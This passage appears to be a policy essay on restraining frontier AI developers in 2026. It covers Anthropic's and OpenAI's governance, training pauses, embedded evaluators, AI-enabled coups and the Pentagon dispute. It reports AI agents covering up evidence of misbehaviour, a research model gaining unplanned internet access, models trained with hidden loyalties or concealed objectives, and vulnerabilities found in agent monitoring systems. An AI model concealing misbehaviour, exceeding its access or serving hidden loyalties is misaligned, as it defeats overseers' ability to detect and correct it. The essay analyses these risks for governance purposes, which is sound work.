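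The situation left uncovered is the most likely one, because the leading American companies are so closely matched. The second row resembles a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop only if named others do the same. Such a promise can be useful because competitors then know they would not be holding back alone. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor before this commitment applies, so a single careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

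Otherwise, Anthropic relies on openness. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If they want to do so largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

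Williams and Freund value these reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. Williams and Freund suggest cheap ways to make its commitments more binding, such as a minimum number of staff for each safety goal.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. In the July 2026 version, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to define. It also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall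 progress constant.

In November, METR said AI accounted for most of the doubling it had estimated in Anthropic's pace. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns capabilities as a whole, so the estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The policy leaves that judgment to the company.

### OpenAI's board and its power to dismiss

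A company's leaders can drop a written policy whenever they want. OpenAI tried to limit who its leaders could be and whom they served. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was legally bound to serve the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, rather than the investors. OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times the money they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

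In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI. In 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic.

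The greatest power of OpenAI's board was to dismiss the chief executive. Four of its six members used it on 17 November 2023, removing Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor the employees had a board seat or a vote, and nobody outside the board could remove its members.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. The board still had all its legal powers, but using them might soon have left it in control of a company with almost no staff. It agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who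 had voted against him left the board.

The board gave no detailed reasons for removing Altman, so employees had little basis for taking its side. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said months later that Altman had withheld information and had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

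The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees might support directors who could show them a frightening test result. But a long halt to training would threaten the shares and work of the people who defeated the board, and a competitor could hire them, so they would have the same reasons to resist.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the assets of charities, were examining the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

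The Foundation can appoint and dismiss all the company's directors. Its safety committee can order the company not to release a model, and on safety and security questions the company's directors must consider only the mission. On paper, this constraint is clearer than the one that failed in 2023. However, the two boards began with almost the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have had to dismiss themselves from the company's board. The new structure also didn't remove the threat that defeated the old board, because employees can still leave and investors can still pay for them to work elsewhere.

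### Anthropic's Trust and its shareholders

Anthropic gave some oversight of the company to people with no financial stake in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as described in 2023, was to have five such trustees and a special class of shares that would let them elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Because the directors choose the chief executive, the trustees can change who runs Anthropic, but only through the board, and they have no general power to stop a training run.

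The 2026 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trustees more direct powers. They can demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But the board only has to consult them before it changes the policy, so they could not have vetoed the removal of the promise to pause. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust deserves much confidence, given its membership and the company's record.

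Stockholders can also override the trustees. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without its consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. This protects investors if the trustees act foolishly, but it also makes the Trust weakest when nearly all stockholders agree that it is costing them too much, as they might during a long pause.

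Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anyone can now become a part-owner, including people who have never thought about AI risk. The listing also makes it easier to hold the company to its statements, because a false claim in a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, which a false claim in a blog post usually does not.

Listing its shares also made it much easier for Anthropic's stockholders to sue over how its directors balance competing interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, but in a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the closing price on 30 November, that was about 18,800 shares, whereas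 2% of just the newly sold shares had cost more than $1.6 billion. The lower threshold helps stockholders who think Anthropic is neglecting profit as well as those who think it is neglecting safety. Courts give directors wide discretion over the balance, so the law protects a board that decides to slow down but doesn't force any board to do so.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the share sale.

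### The pauses of 2026

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed with no live internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that during the pause OpenAI also halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

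These decisions show that a frontier company can stop at short notice. However, OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and the training pause lasted 11 days and followed an incident. A company may be willing to stop while it fixes a known fault but not because of a danger it only suspects.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next AI model by six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

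Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, notes that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. The best independent support comes from the share prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because lying in a prospectus would be legally risky. But the prospectus also shows that the company made the decision weeks before presenting it to the public as an example of restraint.

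The delay's cost to Anthropic is also unclear. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and the delay affects a product that customers would not have seen for months. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. But a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but six weeks is probably too short to qualify.

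An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. For most of that time, Anthropic no longer had a promise to pause. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up more through this delay than through any other known act of restraint, and it did so because its leaders chose to, not because a rule required it. Different leaders might have decided otherwise.

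The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. Delaying one training run can have so little effect because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors do not stop. The estimate comes from a model of the future, so nobody can check it yet, and it does not measure the value of better security. But it suggests that a company acting alone can gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's approach a step in the right direction. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

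Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, though Anthropic may lengthen it.

Research on alignment and security is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. This boundary is hard to draw because some methods, such as one that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, can make a model both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei does not say in his essay who will check which projects used the new model, or whether anyone will publish a record. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computing logs could check much of this, but could not punish a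 violation. Amodei compares such evaluators to bank inspectors, but Karpf argues that bank inspectors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Amodei himself has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

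## Limits imposed from outside

A powerful AI system may outlast the tenure of the careful people who built it, because boards replace chief executives and voters replace presidents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such systems could let one person or a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy, and that either a politician or the head of an AI company could do this.

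### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power and failed, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems gradually replaced soldiers and officials, each replacement could look like ordinary modernisation. The danger comes once so much of the army and civil service is automated that the remaining humans can no longer stop a power grab by refusing to take part.

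Models could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI project, or an employee with enough access, could train a model that passes every security test but serves that person once an army depends on it. If AI systems build their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass that loyalty on to each new generation without further human help.

A few people may also have exclusive access to the strongest systems. If a new model surpasses the best humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, its first users have the equivalent of a large expert staff that nobody else can match. They could use the model before outsiders know it exists.

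No army can yet fight without human soldiers, so the first of these dangers is still a forecast. The danger from exclusive access is closer, because the leading companies already use models much stronger than the ones they sell. Plotters would also have to trust the AI after removing the people who might have controlled it, and a misaligned system could then take power from them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid using their models for coups, audit the models for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, because anyone already able to carry one out has little reason to accept new limits.

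### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who can see training data and talk to staff has a chance of finding a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The aim was harmless, and someone secretly building in a real loyalty would try harder to hide it, but the result is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access.

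In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and the terms vary a great deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
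|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can redact narrow categories such as customer data, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow questions of biological safety | Results that Anthropic permits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
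| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the OpenAI agreements but objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first assessment there covers a single large training run. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A company that controls the scope of an audit can steer it away from a problem without hiding a single document.

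METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood Research, also found some. Knowing about such vulnerabilities would be useful to someone planning to misuse a model.

Finding a problem is less useful if the public can't see the evidence. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress came from a separate review that began before the embedded scheme, and Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's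 work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but a company could give the same reason for withholding any embarrassing evidence.

Evaluators cannot make a company act on what they find, either. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. However, only Anthropic can decide that it has.

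### Employees who speak up

An employee may have watched a problem develop that an evaluator would not know to ask about. Someone who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would probably need help with the training data, the training run or the tests, and any helper could report it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. That protection does not cover staff who go to a journalist or a nonprofit evaluator.

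Three dismissals at OpenAI show how hard such cases are to judge. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Balesni reported being faulted for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any intellectual property. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company gave its reason only orally and without details, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

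OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, employees who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired have reason to avoid all such conversations. A law against retaliation helps them only if they can prove the employer's motive, and the employer can easily cite a breach of confidentiality, since most useful warnings contain confidential information. An arbitrator with access to OpenAI's investigation could at least establish what happened.

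Whistleblowing also depends on human staff knowing what their company is doing. As AI takes over more of the research, a plotter needs fewer helpers, and fewer people know enough to report anything.

### Competitors and branches of government

Competition between developers protects best against one group having exclusive access to the most capable AI. If several developers have models of similar strength, the head of one cannot easily overpower everyone else, and a government can use one company's model to inspect another's for hidden loyalties. This protection disappears if one developer pulls far ahead. Having several companies helps less if they train on each other's outputs or rely on the same software, because their models may then share a flaw. The race between developers also creates its own dangers.

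A competitive market does little to restrain a powerful customer, because if one developer refuses to supply tools for mass surveillance, the customer can go to the developer with the fewest objections.

Sharing AI capabilities among the branches of government is meant to restrain the executive branch. If a president's staff had an AI that could draft a thousand plausible legal justifications in an hour, while judges and legislators relied on human clerks, even an honest court would struggle to keep up. With a comparable system, a legislative committee could search spending records for a secret programme or test whether a military model obeys one official over the law.

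But a legislature or court needs records to examine. In November 2026 a federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology whose co-leaders include Elon Musk of xAI. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that Jackson called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public". The order prohibits destroying the records but does not make them public, and the lawsuit about whether the panel must meet in public continues. Better AI would not help the groups that sued if they never get the documents, or a legislature whose majority does not want to investigate its own party's president.

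### Models that refuse

If AI systems replace soldiers who might have refused to help someone seize power illegitimately, developers can try to train the systems to refuse too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts, voters or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

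Such a rule could stop an official or a company employee who openly asks a model to plan a coup. Publishing it also gives outsiders a standard to test the model against. But a careful plotter could divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks, such as finding a troop schedule or listing broadcasters, and no single request would reveal the purpose. A model may also misjudge a real emergency, in which an elected government needs to act quickly and partly in secret.

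The rule is weakest against Anthropic itself, which also trains Claude not to resist correction or retraining, because developers could not fix a model that resisted them if its values turned out wrong. Anthropic's leaders could therefore train a version without the rule. The constitution also says that it covers the company's mainline models, not every specialised one. Outsiders would have to confirm that the models used inside the company and by the military follow the published text.

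### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. Six months later it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

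Anthropic had a lot to lose, because it held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

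Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked part of the government's action in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith does not fit that description. Lin also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

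The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on the other law, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, ruled that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter.

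The majority had some evidence of a practical problem. Claude had declined government users' requests, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure what to expect. The judges thought officials could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

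Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, when the ruling still stood. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has assessed that figure.

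The government's position has some merit. Davidson and colleagues also fear the power of a company that can change how an army's AI behaves, and a democracy should not have to rely on a chief executive's good intentions for its defence. But a hidden loyalty is dangerous because nobody knows about it, and Anthropic had stated its two limits openly. The Pentagon could have just ended the contract and bought another model. By also barring contractors from using Claude in defence work, it showed every other supplier that keeping such a limit might lose them business with contractors as well.

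Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrain the Pentagon, which can use other companies' models. The limits covered surveillance of citizens and weapons that need no soldier to fire them, both of which would be useful in a coup. The main restraint on those uses is now the law, which the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret.

The appeal ruling also creates a difficulty for models that refuse to help with a coup. A coup is illegal, so such a refusal is in principle compatible with "all lawful uses", and the court did not rule on that case. But a commander could not know in advance how a model would classify a disputed order, and the majority treated similar uncertainty as a security risk. A legislature could remove the conflict by requiring military models to refuse specified illegal orders. Companies would then no longer have to choose the limits.

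### Who checks the checker

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. A nonprofit with its own funding avoids that conflict of interest, but it still needs the company's permission to enter the building and may soften a report to keep its access.

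Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several frontier companies would be worth a much more serious attack.

Government inspectors could demand access instead of requesting it, but they would answer to the executive, which might favor a friendly company and harass one that had refused it something. Adding another inspector to oversee them would raise the same concern about that inspector. It would be better for bodies with different interests to oversee each other: evaluators publish their findings, courts hear complaints against the government, legislators fund the inspectors, and companies can contest findings.

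These bodies must not share a point of failure. Suppose three checks each have a 40% chance of detecting a hidden loyalty. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three rely on the same logs and the plotter can alter them, three checks may be no better than one. METR has warned that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

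### Dispersing power without losing the brake

Dispersing power makes a coup harder, but it can also make a dangerous project harder to stop. If a government orders five developers to halt and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, there is only a 59% chance that all five will stop. With a single project the chance is 90%, but power is concentrated in one place.

Separating the power to stop a system from the power to use it eases this conflict. A regulator who can cut the electricity to a training run does not gain the ability to plan wars with the model. Military use of a powerful model could require several bodies to agree, while any one of them could order a short halt.

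The power to stop developers can still be abused if its holder can choose which ones to stop. A government that halted every developer except one would give that developer exclusive access to the strongest systems. To prevent this, a law could apply the same thresholds to every developer and make each halt expire unless a court renews it. Judges would then have to review an emergency order during the emergency. In April 2026 the appeals court was reluctant to overrule the military during a conflict, although the order before it concerned only one supplier.

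## Why attempts to gain power provoke opposition

Courts, evaluators and rival companies can restrain someone who already has power. People also resist attempts to gain power, often before they know how it would be used. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) warned that people working on AI safety were provoking this resistance and paying too little attention to it.

### Ngo's three claims

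Ngo first claims that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI. They favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, keep some research and model weights secret, and recruit students, some still in high school. Ngo thinks they seek more power than most other advocacy groups do, because they judge actions mainly by their consequences, many of them believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and they have concentrated on a small elite with similar motives. He doesn't conclude that they are selfish or that their strategies are wrong, since getting anything done takes some power.

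Ngo claims that people resist attempts to gain power, whatever the motive. Even when the arguments for a policy are good, people look at how it would change the balance of power. He considers this habit useful, because people who want power can usually find an argument for having it. The backlash he lists includes criticism of developers for withholding models and of billionaires for funding the field. Journalists portrayed AI safety as a conspiracy, and AI ethics researchers asked whose values the models would follow. An accelerationist movement grew up around open-source AI. Critch expected plans for pivotal acts to cause fear, which would be an extreme case of this backlash.

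Ngo thinks advocates should accept some backlash, because avoiding it is often worse than the bad publicity. But the damage to their reputation builds up, and an "us against them" attitude makes it harder for either side to find out what is true.

Third, he claims that the struggles will get worse. Few people fought over AI while they thought controlling it was unimportant. As more come to think it matters, people who are extremely good at winning such fights will join in, and any strategy that depends on beating them will become riskier.

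Ngo suggests three remedies. Advocates should do more work that people accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power. They should also care more about decision-makers' competence and less about whether those decision-makers already worry about AI, because the danger will become harder to miss. Ngo thinks the most important remedy may be to stop believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome. A person who believes this has to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Others resist, which makes the planner more worried and leads them to seek more control. Ngo argues that everyone, except possibly the president of the United States, should instead do things that help if the wider world cooperates.

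*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), a published talk, describes a field that first worked out its ideas, then built organisations, and was now affecting national politics. A bad law can harm a whole country, while the harm from a failed start-up is limited. As a warning, Ngo blamed environmentalism for climate change because environmentalists had blocked nuclear power. He told the audience to discount such claims by about a fifth. One reader thought that was not enough, since companies were already burning coal, oil and gas.

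The talk also better explains why reasonable people oppose each other over AI. Some mainly fear that AI will let small groups do enormous damage, for instance with biological weapons, so they want central control. Others mainly fear that a few people will control AI, so they want to spread it widely. Each side opposes the other's solution because it would increase the danger they fear most. Ngo wants rules that both sides could trust, with checks and balances like those in the US Constitution.

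### Replies to Ngo

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the 2024 post, and OpenAI was seeking far more power than any advocacy group. He disclosed his job and acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but said that people already expect it of them. OpenAI's pursuit of power does not refute his argument, but the argument does not account for the many advocates who want power in order to restrain companies like OpenAI. If those advocates stop seeking power, the companies will keep theirs.

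Ngo's definition of structural power-seeking is also very broad. Any effective campaign raises money and tries to influence officials, so a group can't use the label to decide which plans to drop. Ngo offers reasons to think that AI safety advocates are unusual in this respect, but no measurements. The idea is more useful as a prediction that proposers will meet more resistance the more power their plan would give them.

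A later commenter on the post accepts Ngo's facts but denies that better behaviour would have helped much. Americans' party loyalties now line up with so much else that any prominent issue tends to divide them by party. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, and on this view that attention brings polarisation however tactful they are. But voters had not divided by party over AI by late 2025. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Politicians were already dividing, as Trump pushed to stop state regulation and Democrats campaigned for limits on AI.

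Another reader rejected Ngo's third remedy, arguing that human survival might depend on restricting open-source models or centralising AI development, so safety advocates should be ready to win a power struggle if necessary. The disagreement is largely about timing. Ngo expects more people to worry as AI improves, while his critic fears that AI could start improving itself too fast for institutions to react. Public opinion has moved the way Ngo expected, though it can take years for public concern to lead to new laws. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

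### Who decides which risks to take

Ngo's argument is mostly the practical one that advocates who seek power may see it backfire. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, object even to successful attempts. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a tiny minority should not have privileged influence over the fate of humanity.

They trace the field's dominant approach to three beliefs: that technology should turn humans into something better, that the right act is the one that creates the most total well-being, and that the far future usually matters more than the present. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, a much broader family of views that includes the second belief.

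These beliefs affect which risks a person will accept. Under Bostrom's definition, a future in which humanity lives well for a billion years but never develops much more technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who agrees has much more reason to risk building advanced AI than someone who would be content with that future, even if both think disaster equally likely. Better forecasts can't settle their disagreement, so Cremer and Kemp want the people who would bear the risk to decide.

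Critics also worry that people will use the fear of extinction to justify extreme measures. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. Bostrom has discussed preventing catastrophes by making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which an aspiring dictator could easily misuse.

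Cremer and Kemp recommend recruiting researchers with more varied values and putting policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect this to make decisions better as well as fairer, because diverse groups can correct each other's mistakes and citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

Advocates of AI regulation have a fairly good answer to this objection. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Anthropic's founders have a weaker answer, since no electorate approved their bet on building dangerous AI carefully. But democracy does not solve every problem. Most people whom American AI could harm cannot vote in American elections, and future generations cannot vote at all. Assemblies also take time, and a developer may have to decide within days whether a model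 is safe to run.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns

The 2026 US elections were the first large test of heavy political spending by both sides of the argument about AI. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. An ordinary political action committee can give directly to candidates, but under much tighter limits. Anthropic set one up in April, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that each employee can give it at most $5,000 a year.

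The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 to support light federal AI regulation that overrides state laws. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC network that spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes the method as helping candidates with ads that focus on whatever voters care about and hardly mention the industry. Within months, Public First was started to support stricter rules. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called Leading the Future "the forcing function".

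| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stronger safeguards | Light national rules that override state laws |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled at the time of the count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $15 million for | More than $8 million against |

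News reports often describe the two networks as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which is only roughly right. Leading the Future's money came from individuals and investors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network.

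Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Many other donors are unknown because nonprofits like Public First Action do not have to name them.

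Anthropic gave at most 40% of the money Public First Action had raised after Anthropic's July donation, not half of $80 million, as Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows that the group had already passed $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Anthropic's donation of another $20 million in July brought the total to at least $100 million. Other donors therefore gave at least $60 million, close to what Public First says it spent on the elections, so the group could have kept Anthropic's money out of them. But a donation for public education still helps a campaign if it frees other money for advertisements.

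### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents promptly.

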